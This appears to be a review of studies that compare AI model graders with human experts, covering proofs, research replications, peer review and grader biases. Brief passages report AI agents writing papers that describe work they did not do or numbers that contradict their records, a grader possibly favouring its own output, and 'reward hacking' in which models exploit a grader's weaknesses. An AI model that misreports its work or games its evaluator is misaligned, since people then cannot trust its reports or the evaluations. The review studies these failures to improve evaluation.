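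The agreement figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was likely to grade unreliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code and had trouble with sounds other than speech. An expert with an ordinary computer could handle most of these tasks. OpenAI made the grader public as a cheaper option but still recommended human experts and did not consider it "a full substitute for industry expert graders". GPT-5 is no longer among OpenAI's strongest models, so a grader built on a newer one might come closer to the experts.

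### Blind grading and approving a verdict

In the German and Thai studies, the experts graded without seeing the model's marks. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) used a different design. Its benchmark covers the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea, where a wrong answer about which substances to keep apart can cause a fire or explosion. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers to 360 open questions as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

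To validate the grader, Thomas and colleagues had it score 90 answers from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, such as factual accuracy and clarity, and explain each score. Two experts from the company behind the benchmark then reviewed a random 100 of these 450 scores. They saw each score with its explanation and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. One expert chose 4 or 5 for 74% of the scores and the other for 71%. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the model tracks human grading closely, but the experts did not grade the answers themselves.

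| | Grading blind | Approving a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert sees | The work | The work, the model's score and its reasons |
| What the expert decides | What grade the work deserves | Whether the model's grade is acceptable |
| What counts as agreement | The two grades match or are close | The expert does not object strongly enough |

The second design tends to produce higher agreement, partly because an expert may accept a range of scores but can give only one when grading blind. Suppose an expert grading 100 answers blind would match the model's score on 50 and differ by one point on another 30. If the expert accepts one-point differences when reviewing the model's scores, the approval rate is 80%, whereas blind grading would show exact agreement on only 50%.

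Seeing the score can also change the expert's opinion. An expert who would have given a 3 may accept the model's 4, especially when a fluent explanation supplies reasons for it. To notice that an answer omits a safety requirement, the expert has to read the answer independently, and may not look for the omission while checking an explanation that doesn't mention it. Approving a score is also less work than producing one. Thomas and colleagues did not have the experts grade the same answers blind, so it is unknown how much these effects raised the 74% and 71%.

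The same problem affects the agreement between the two experts. Both had seen the same score and explanation from the model, which may account for some of their agreement when they rated the scores. Their weighted kappa on those ratings was 0.79, which would normally suggest a dependable standard. On whether the explanations were precise, plausible or incorrect, their kappa was only 0.12.

The scores the experts did not endorse are more informative than the approvals. Each expert withheld approval from more than a quarter of the model's scores, even after reading its reasons. If seeing the model's verdict makes experts more lenient, blind grading would have revealed more disagreement.

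The review also tested a different kind of grading from the one the benchmark uses. The experts assessed scores from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clarity and coherence, while the benchmark uses a single verdict of correct, partly correct or incorrect. A model could judge clarity well and still accept a wrong rule about storing explosives. A better check would have the experts first grade a sample of answers blind, using the benchmark's three labels. They could then look at the model's verdicts where the two differed and correct any mistakes of their own, while their original grades stayed on record.

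## Comparisons with experts in mathematics and research

Mathematics has a firmer standard than law because a proof either establishes its result or doesn't. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs are in prose and need a grader who can follow the argument. Standards are looser in research. A grader can compare a replication with the published result but has no such reference for a new paper, and some arguments concern questions that nobody knows how to settle.

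### Olympiad proofs

Models grade short final answers almost perfectly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced a set of tests based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, along with automatic graders. One grader compared 800 final answers with the correct ones and agreed with human experts on 791.

The same work reports two results on proof grading that seem to conflict. ProofAutoGrader marked proofs by 14 AI systems on 30 easier and 30 harder problems. Its average marks for the systems correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. But on IMO-GradingBench, where a model sorts single proofs into correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect, the best of five models (OpenAI's o3) chose the experts' category only 54.0% of the time.

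Part of the explanation is that averages hide errors on single proofs. Suppose a grader's marks are typically off by 2 points on the scale from 0 to 7, at random and in either direction. Over 30 proofs, the error in the average shrinks to 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points, or about 5% of full marks. On the harder problems, the experts' scores for the 14 systems ran from 3% to 66%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The expected correlation is therefore

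17 / √(17² + 5²) ≈ 0.96

although an error of 2 points on a single proof could cost a contestant a medal.

ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* therefore recommends using it alongside human checks when individual grades matter. Across 170 internal systems from the same project, which were probably closer in ability, the correlation fell to 0.87.

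### What a reference solution adds

The two tests also gave the graders different information. ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem, while the models on IMO-GradingBench saw only the problem and the proof. Without a reference solution, a grader has to work out for itself whether the proof is correct, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* measured how much a reference solution and marking scheme help models grade by having them grade 48 solutions with and without both. The researchers made these solutions by altering correct answers to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. For each one, they picked a target grade at random and planted errors that should lower the score to that grade.

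| | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.76 |
| Best model, with reference and marking scheme | below 0.70 |
| Best model, with neither | 0.53 |

The two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85%. If anything, the comparison with models favours the models, because it uses the grade the experts agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes than one expert's first attempt. But the sample is narrow, with 48 variants of six problems, and stronger models have come out since.

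GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts without a reference solution, because they often failed to follow it and made things up. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports a more favourable result for small models on ordinary examinations. With a rubric, the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer. Without that answer, scores rose and the graders agreed less. This measures agreement between models rather than with experts, and following an olympiad proof probably takes more skill than matching an exam answer. For pass-or-fail grades on AI-written proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models did as well as leading ones at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring several graders to pass a proof unanimously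 let through fewer bad proofs, while a majority vote rejected fewer good ones.

The way a model uses the marking scheme also matters. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* describes a method called MABGrader, in which a model writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, focusing on the marks that look most plausible or that it has examined least. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek V4 Flash barely improved, from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it cannot grade a proof of a new theorem.

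A reference can also mislead a grader, as in the German law cases. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of grades for solution quality, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. On one of the later parts of a problem, the figures were 93% and 33%. The model often found a real mistake but penalized it too heavily. It also required more steps to be spelled out, and sometimes marked students down for using a different method from the instructor's. One of the rubrics in *QEDBENCH* (2026) lets solutions omit steps that a specialist would find trivial.

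A well-validated grader can become less reliable when AI systems start to optimize for its marks. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians blindly marked one full run of proofs from each of two models, and their marks largely matched the automatic ones. The paper recommends treating any divergence between expert and automatic marks as a possible sign that a system has learned to exploit the grader.

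### Research-level proofs

Experts agree less about harder mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions. They marked overall progress on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the same mark in 56% of comparisons and marks within one point of each other in 90%. Random marks would be within one point 62.5% of the time. The graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was wrong.

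In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, a model grader and two experts classified the errors in AI-written answers. In one condition, the model agreed with each expert less than the experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.48 and 0.50, against 0.57). In another, it agreed with each of them more (0.64 and 0.55, against 0.52). But the model seemed to miss subtle mistakes in definitions, and its estimate of how many proofs were correct matched the experts' for only one of the systems it graded, GPT-5 (82% against 81%).

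Making a grader stricter doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a structured grading procedure under which a model called Luna-6 accepted bad prose proofs up to 2.5 times less often. The models also rejected more good proofs, so overall agreement with human graders did not rise. On proofs written as computer code, the procedure did raise agreement from 54.2% to 63.3%.

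### Replications of published research

*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The rubrics divide the replications into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the team built a model grader. It grades each requirement separately, using the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files.

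To validate the grader, the team graded five partial replications by hand and compared their grades with the grader's. F1 here is the balanced measure used for HealthBench.

| Grader | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini, which did almost as well as o1 at a twelfth of the cost. o3-mini graded 83% of requirements correctly. Papers have 416 requirements on average, so it makes about 70 errors per replication. As with olympiad proofs, many of these errors cancel out in the total score if the grader is not consistently lenient or harsh, but five replications are too few to show whether it is.

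*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer grader, Claude Sonnet 5, on a much larger scale. Four AI agents tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent papers, and the model then graded their attempts. It was told to treat the agent's own report as unverified, trace every number to the program run that produced it, and recalculate results from saved files where necessary. Three people divided up all 396 attempts that got started, so that one person graded each attempt, and they did not see the model's scores.

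The model passed 73 attempts, and its F1 was 0.82 on whether an attempt had reproduced the result. If the human graders passed the same number, they and the model agreed on about 60 of those passes, and the model wrongly passed about 13 attempts and wrongly failed another 13. The F1 is close to PaperBench's 0.83, but comparing the two doesn't show whether model graders have improved since 2025, because PaperBench scored verdicts on single requirements, while Salunkhe and colleagues scored a verdict on each whole attempt. Each attempt also had only one human grader, so the results don't show how often two people would have disagreed.

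Other validations are weaker. In *SA-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored how faithfully code reproduced a paper's claims. People who checked 200 of these scores agreed with about 87%, but they were reviewing the model's scores instead of grading blind. Most disagreements were over whether a core mechanism was incomplete or missing. Social science replications may be harder to grade. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), three people with research experience reached an alpha of only 0.59 when grading 128 steps of such replications.

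### Open research problems

A specialist can say in advance what a good paper on a new research problem would have to establish, even though there is no published result to match. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. A model drafted rubrics from the conditions the scientists set for a good paper, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every problem, and GPT-6 Astra graded all 135. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

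A paper had to pass every question in the rubric, which made the result sensitive to grading errors. If a rubric had 30 questions and the grader had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a good paper on each one, it would reject 45% of good papers. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents being graded. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on the integrity check, compared with 6 for the next best agent. It may well have been the most honest agent, or it may have graded its own work more leniently. Which of these is true can't be determined from the scores alone.

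### AI reviewers at conferences and journals

Peer review has no rubric that lists the right criticisms, and human reviewers are a noisy standard. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analyzed a large database of reviews and found that a paper's assessment depended more on who judged it than on the paper.

The AI conference AAAI ran a large pilot of AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for research, based on 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and organizers. But the survey was optional, and it measured whether people liked the reviews, and an author may find a review helpful even though it missed the paper's worst flaw.

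In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed the individual points in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Checking whether each point is correct is a better test than measuring agreement between reviewers, because two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time. A human and an AI reviewer did so 5.1% of the time. Replacing one human reviewer with a model would therefore leave a panel almost as varied as before.

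The study concludes that AI reviewers can add to a human panel but not replace it. One problem with replacing the whole panel is that two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, but made only about half of the panel's specific criticisms.

*ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that its AI reviewers were good at checking facts and covering the literature, but weaker at judging new methods and theoretical contributions. It also reports that the AI reviews were better than the average human review, but a model made that assessment.

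AI reviewers have also overrated papers written by AI. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schmidgall and colleagues in which models gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another project they cite, the share of AI-written papers that seemed comparable to human ones ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model graded them. In a third, an automated review accepted 10 of 45 AI-written manuscripts, and 59% of the human reviews of those 10 found invented or unsupported claims.

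*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes the one large randomized trial, which tested AI as an aid to human reviewers. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews for the 2025 ICLR conference on machine learning, and 43% of them received AI suggestions. The suggestions helped make reviews clearer and better structured. People still wrote the reviews and decided which papers to accept, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI can replace them.

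### Ten pairs of research reports

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge which of two research reports is better, an even less well-defined task. They built a system that proposes unusual research directions, then used an automated pipeline to turn its proposals and those of rival methods into reports. GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs.

To check GPT-5.5's judgements, 50 people with a graduate degree and expertise in computer science or AI were recruited online. Each person compared one pair of reports without knowing which methods had produced them, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements (95% interval: 54% to 80%), while two experts judging the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority of experts on 8 of the 10 pairs.

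Artiles and colleagues conclude that the model follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does. There is too little data to support this, since the interval for the model includes the experts' 58%. A fairer comparison is with a grader that always sides with the majority. Given the experts' 58%, such a grader would have agreed with individual experts on 72% to 78% of judgements, more than GPT-5.5 did. Random guessing would match the majority on at least 8 of 10 pairs about 5% of the time.

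It is also unclear what the agreement rates mean for accuracy. If one report in each pair really is better and the experts make independent errors, 58% agreement means each expert is right about 70% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with them on 70% of judgements, and one that is right only 60% of the time would agree on 54%. Both figures are inside the interval, so GPT-5.5 could be nearly perfect or only slightly better than guessing.

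Ten pairs are enough to suggest that GPT-5.5 does better than chance and does not differ wildly from the experts, but not to show that it could replace them or that it ranks the methods correctly. An interval of 5 points either way would require about 330 judgements, or 67 pairs with five experts each, and more if judgements on the same pair are correlated. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their human study is small. Two of them co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools.

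*FinResearchBench II* (2026), a larger study of financial reports, found a similar pattern. Three models and analysts with about ten years' experience judged 4,052 rubric items. Models agreed with analysts on 84.8% of judgements, and analysts agreed with each other on 81.1%. When the three models disagreed about an item, the analysts were also divided 60% of the time, so disagreement between models is a useful warning that experts may disagree too. But each judgement covered a single criterion, which is easier than deciding which of two reports is better.

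### When models and experts value different things

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR conference, gives a reason model graders may misjudge research. It covers 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One system summarized the documents in each field in a single step. Another followed a series of structured prompts that told it to bring out hidden assumptions, look for gaps, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

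Models from three companies all scored the structured version higher in every field, by 8% to 32%. When given no scoring criteria, models from two families preferred it in 96.2% of comparisons. But of four experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and kept closer to the facts, one preferred the structured version for its depth of inference, and one saw no real difference.

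The models gave the structured version its highest scores for bringing out assumptions. The experts who preferred the simple version felt that the structured one stated things everyone in the field knew. Specialist papers often leave assumptions unstated because specialists take them for granted, so a model can rate an analysis as insightful for spelling out what an expert finds obvious.

This explanation is plausible, and the agreement between models from different companies does not count against it, since the models may share a taste. But four experts across three fields are too few to establish what experts in general prefer, and one of them agreed with the models. The study's claim that any AI grader would make this mistake goes well beyond its evidence.

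### Arguments without an answer key

Much work on the risks of advanced AI, like most philosophy, consists mainly of argument because no experiment or proof would settle the question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose grading the arguments instead of the conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that an objection to it is relevant, or that it rests on a misreading.

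Their dataset consists of short texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of each critique. The experts rate how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, how correct and clear the critique is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it addresses a single issue, and how good it is overall. A single rating takes several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, according to the same team's post *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*.

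One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim. Claude Opus 4 rated the critique 0.9.

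Cooper and colleagues compared the raters by calculating a weighted average distance between two sets of ratings, where 0 means the sets are identical. The table shows the distance from the first ratings of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly everything.

| Critiques also rated by | Number | That expert's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
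| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, gave ratings further from Cooper's than any of the other experts did. Four to six experts independently rated each critique in a random subset of 52, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, after which only three large disagreements remained. On one critique, experts with opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct still largely agreed on the critique's strength, which fits the idea behind the dataset.

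Models have improved since. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe an enlarged dataset of 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is 85 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues expect the best models to start approaching this ceiling in about a year. A model at the ceiling could still rate every critique too highly, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation.

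The main objection is that very few people set the standard. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a high score largely means agreeing with her and a few colleagues. Discussion may have removed mistakes, but it can also spread one person's view. Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she and the strongest model graders differed most, which could pull the standard towards the models. The experts' opinions on contested questions sometimes affect their ratings too. For example, one critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, so its strength depends on how much weight a rater gives to the known objections to that view. The team found such cases less common than differences of interpretation, but accepts that other raters might have produced different results.

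Style can also mislead model graders here. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any training, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. The difference may be exaggerated, because the dataset's builders deliberately included model-written critiques that were hard for AI graders to judge or that AI graders rated highly.

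After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen gave none of these critiques a score of 0.9 or more. It also closed about half the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques, and the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques. The researchers hope to use such graders to train models to argue better, but they expect a major problem with "reward hacking", in which models learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of reasoning well. For example, if the grader overrates polished but empty critiques, models would learn to write them.

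## Controlled experiments on what sways a model's grades

Comparing a model's grades with experts' grades can show that they differ, but rarely why. To find the cause, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they change one feature of the work, such as its length or formatting, while keeping its quality fixed, and check whether the grade changes.

The drawback of these experiments is that the changes are artificial. Researchers may pair a polished wrong answer with a plain right one, a combination that is probably rarer in real work. If a grader misjudges 10% of such pairs, and they make up 5% of the pairs it grades in real work, the bias causes errors in only 0.5% of its verdicts.

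### Twelve irrelevant features

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests how twelve irrelevant features affect model graders. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For stylistic features, a model rewrote the better answer to remove the feature and the worse answer to add it. They kept a rewritten pair only if a second model still picked the answer people had chosen. For other features, they changed the context around the answers, for instance by adding a claim that most people prefer the worse one.

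The table shows what share of each grader's correct verdicts became wrong after the change.

| Feature that favours the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 66.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 41.1% |
| Confident tone | 5.9% | 10.3% | 35.3% |
| Appeal to an authority | 3.1% | 5.6% | 28.2% |
| Claim that most people prefer it | 19.5% | 8.8% | 43.6% |
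| All twelve features | 10.2% | 12.3% | 35.2% |

Across 18 graders, the overall figure ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically for grading. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier.

These percentages overstate the damage to the best graders, because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The tests of racial and gender bias are also hard to interpret, because they put a sentence such as "I am black" at the start of the better answer. A grader might mark that answer down because the sentence is irrelevant, whatever identity it mentions.

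Accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor guide to these weaknesses. Two reward models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on those pairs, but the changes overturned 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that models differ in which features they favour, and warns anyone choosing a grader that a single figure for agreement with people can hide these differences.

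### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on pairs of answers for which the right verdict was a tie. In one set, padding made one answer about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, the two answers had the same content, but one used headings, bold type and lists while the other was plain prose. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

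| | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |

The length test used only 50 pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for short answers amounts to six pairs. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five models chose it at least 88% of the time. Using a different measure, Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length in 21 models on MT-Bench.

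Formatting had a larger effect than length in four of the five models. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge a small sample of 30 pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The other four models chose it much more often, 73% to 97% of the time.

### Citations, and the cost of ignoring them

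Newer models are also easily swayed by signs of authority. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took 200 answers and made a second version of each, adding source titles and citation markers but keeping the substance the same. The right verdict was again a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Naming a source had a strong effect even without the other citation formatting, and extra length did not explain the result.

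When one answer was plainly wrong, however, the three models chose the right one at least 93% of the time, even when only the wrong one had citations. Citations therefore matter most when two answers are close in quality, as answers from competing AI systems often are.

Instructions meant to stop citations from swaying a grader can also make it call two answers tied when one is better. Zhao and colleagues tested such instructions on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With no instruction about citations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, a stress test with insistent instructions to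 call ties, Claude's rate fell to 11% and GPT-5.5's to 2%.

The instruction thus made verdicts worse that had needed no correction. Testing it only on equivalent answers would have made it look successful, because a tie is the right verdict for those. A remedy for bias also has to be tested on pairs with a real but modest difference in quality.

Zhao and colleagues got better results by splitting the grading into two steps. The model first reduced each answer to a record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compared the records. This brought the three models back to 97% to 100%, at more than five times the cost. However, the first step already does part of the grading, because it records missing support.

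How well other remedies work depends on the model. Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance.

### Skewed example grades

A grader's prompt often includes a few graded examples, and these can bias its grades. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject 200 answers to questions about videos, using four examples each time. Only the examples changed. Two people had also graded every answer, and another model settled their disagreements, which left 56.5% of the answers accepted.

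| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Examples skewed towards acceptance inflated the acceptance rate by 29.5 points on one dataset and 19.5 points on a second, while examples skewed towards rejection hardly changed it on either. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model is already biased towards accepting, so accepted examples add to that bias while rejected ones must first offset it.

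Percent agreement would not have revealed the problem, because the grader differed from the human verdict on fewer answers with the skewed examples (73) than with the first balanced set (82). The balanced examples gave a nearly correct acceptance rate only because the grader's many wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out.

The study used one small model and one skewed set of examples in each direction, and the set skewed towards acceptance also had a different mix of questions. A larger model may be less affected by the examples. Still, people who write prompts tend to pick good answers as examples, which is the skew that inflated the grades, and balancing the examples takes no extra work.

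### Self-preference

Several of the comparisons with experts raised the suspicion that models favour their own work, or that of models in the same family. This is hard to prove, since a strong model's answers may deserve the high grades it gives them.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of a grader's bias towards its own model family can be badly misleading, because it also reflects the quality of the answers. Models from four families compared answers by smaller and larger models of the same families, and no model graded its own answers. The measure was how much more a grader supported its own family's answers than the others. By this measure, the Qwen grader favoured its family by 16 points, and the Yi grader did not favour its family at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, and across the four families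 the measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the answers.

The better test holds the answers fixed and changes the grader. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the others. Both families had a 7.6-point advantage, and the average across all four families was 6.7. That is enough to reorder close competitors, since it exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking. Familiarity may explain part of this. Each word of a text was about twice as predictable to a grader from the same family, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect.

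A grader's uncertainty can also be mistaken for self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly often lacks the knowledge to see that another model's answer is better. To separate the two effects, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning and other models' worse answers about 32.3%, so only the difference of 6.8 points is self-preference. Across 16 mostly older models, uncertainty accounted on average for 89.6% of the effect that earlier methods had measured.

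Among current models, self-preference may depend on whether the grader knows whose work it is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the other models' choices, but nearly all the other graders rated Kimi's choices highly too. After excluding two graders that gave almost everything the same score, and adjusting for quality and each grader's harshness, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference (0.003 points).

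They then told the graders whose choices they were looking at, sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", and all ten graders shifted in this direction. It made no difference who had really made the choice. The label also raised overall scores for research proposals by 0.2 points out of 10.

The blind result is limited because the models chose from ready-made sentences, so a grader could not favour its own writing style, and the familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured would act through style. Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution, but it may not remove a preference of this kind. Using graders from several model families, each balanced against the others, addresses that preference.

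### The biases of human graders

Experts have biases too, so a fair comparison would put them through the same experiments. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who thought well of a soldier in one respect tended to rate him highly in unrelated ones. Similarly, an examiner who admires a candidate's prose may grade the reasoning generously. The order of grading also matters, because an average essay can look weak after an excellent one, and a tired examiner may read the last scripts less carefully than the first.

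People share some of the weaknesses found in models. The contracts professors who compared AI answers with their colleagues' answers chose the longer ones more often, although the longer answers may also have been better. Chae and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2026) on how labels naming the author influence both people and models. But few experiments give experts and models the same altered material, and Soumik's check of formatting used only two people. For most of the twelve features in JudgeBiasBench, it is therefore unknown whether experts would do better than current models.

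Models do not tire, and they can judge the same pair in both orders without remembering their first verdict. But a model's bias affects everything it grades, while one examiner's quirks affect only the scripts that examiner marks. A panel of people averages out some of its members' quirks, but a panel of models can do this only if the models make different mistakes.

### Errors common to several models

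They often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If three graders are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong on

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

of the pairs, so the panel should be right about 98% of the time. The real panel was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than its members. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the majority vote was right 68% of the time and the average member 71%.

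A standard formula expresses the loss as a number of independent graders. If n graders have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For these three models the correlation ρ was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to 3 / 2.12 ≈ 1.4 independent graders. An unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.56 ≈ 1.8.

Using models from different companies did not make the graders more independent, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models on their own, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' errors.

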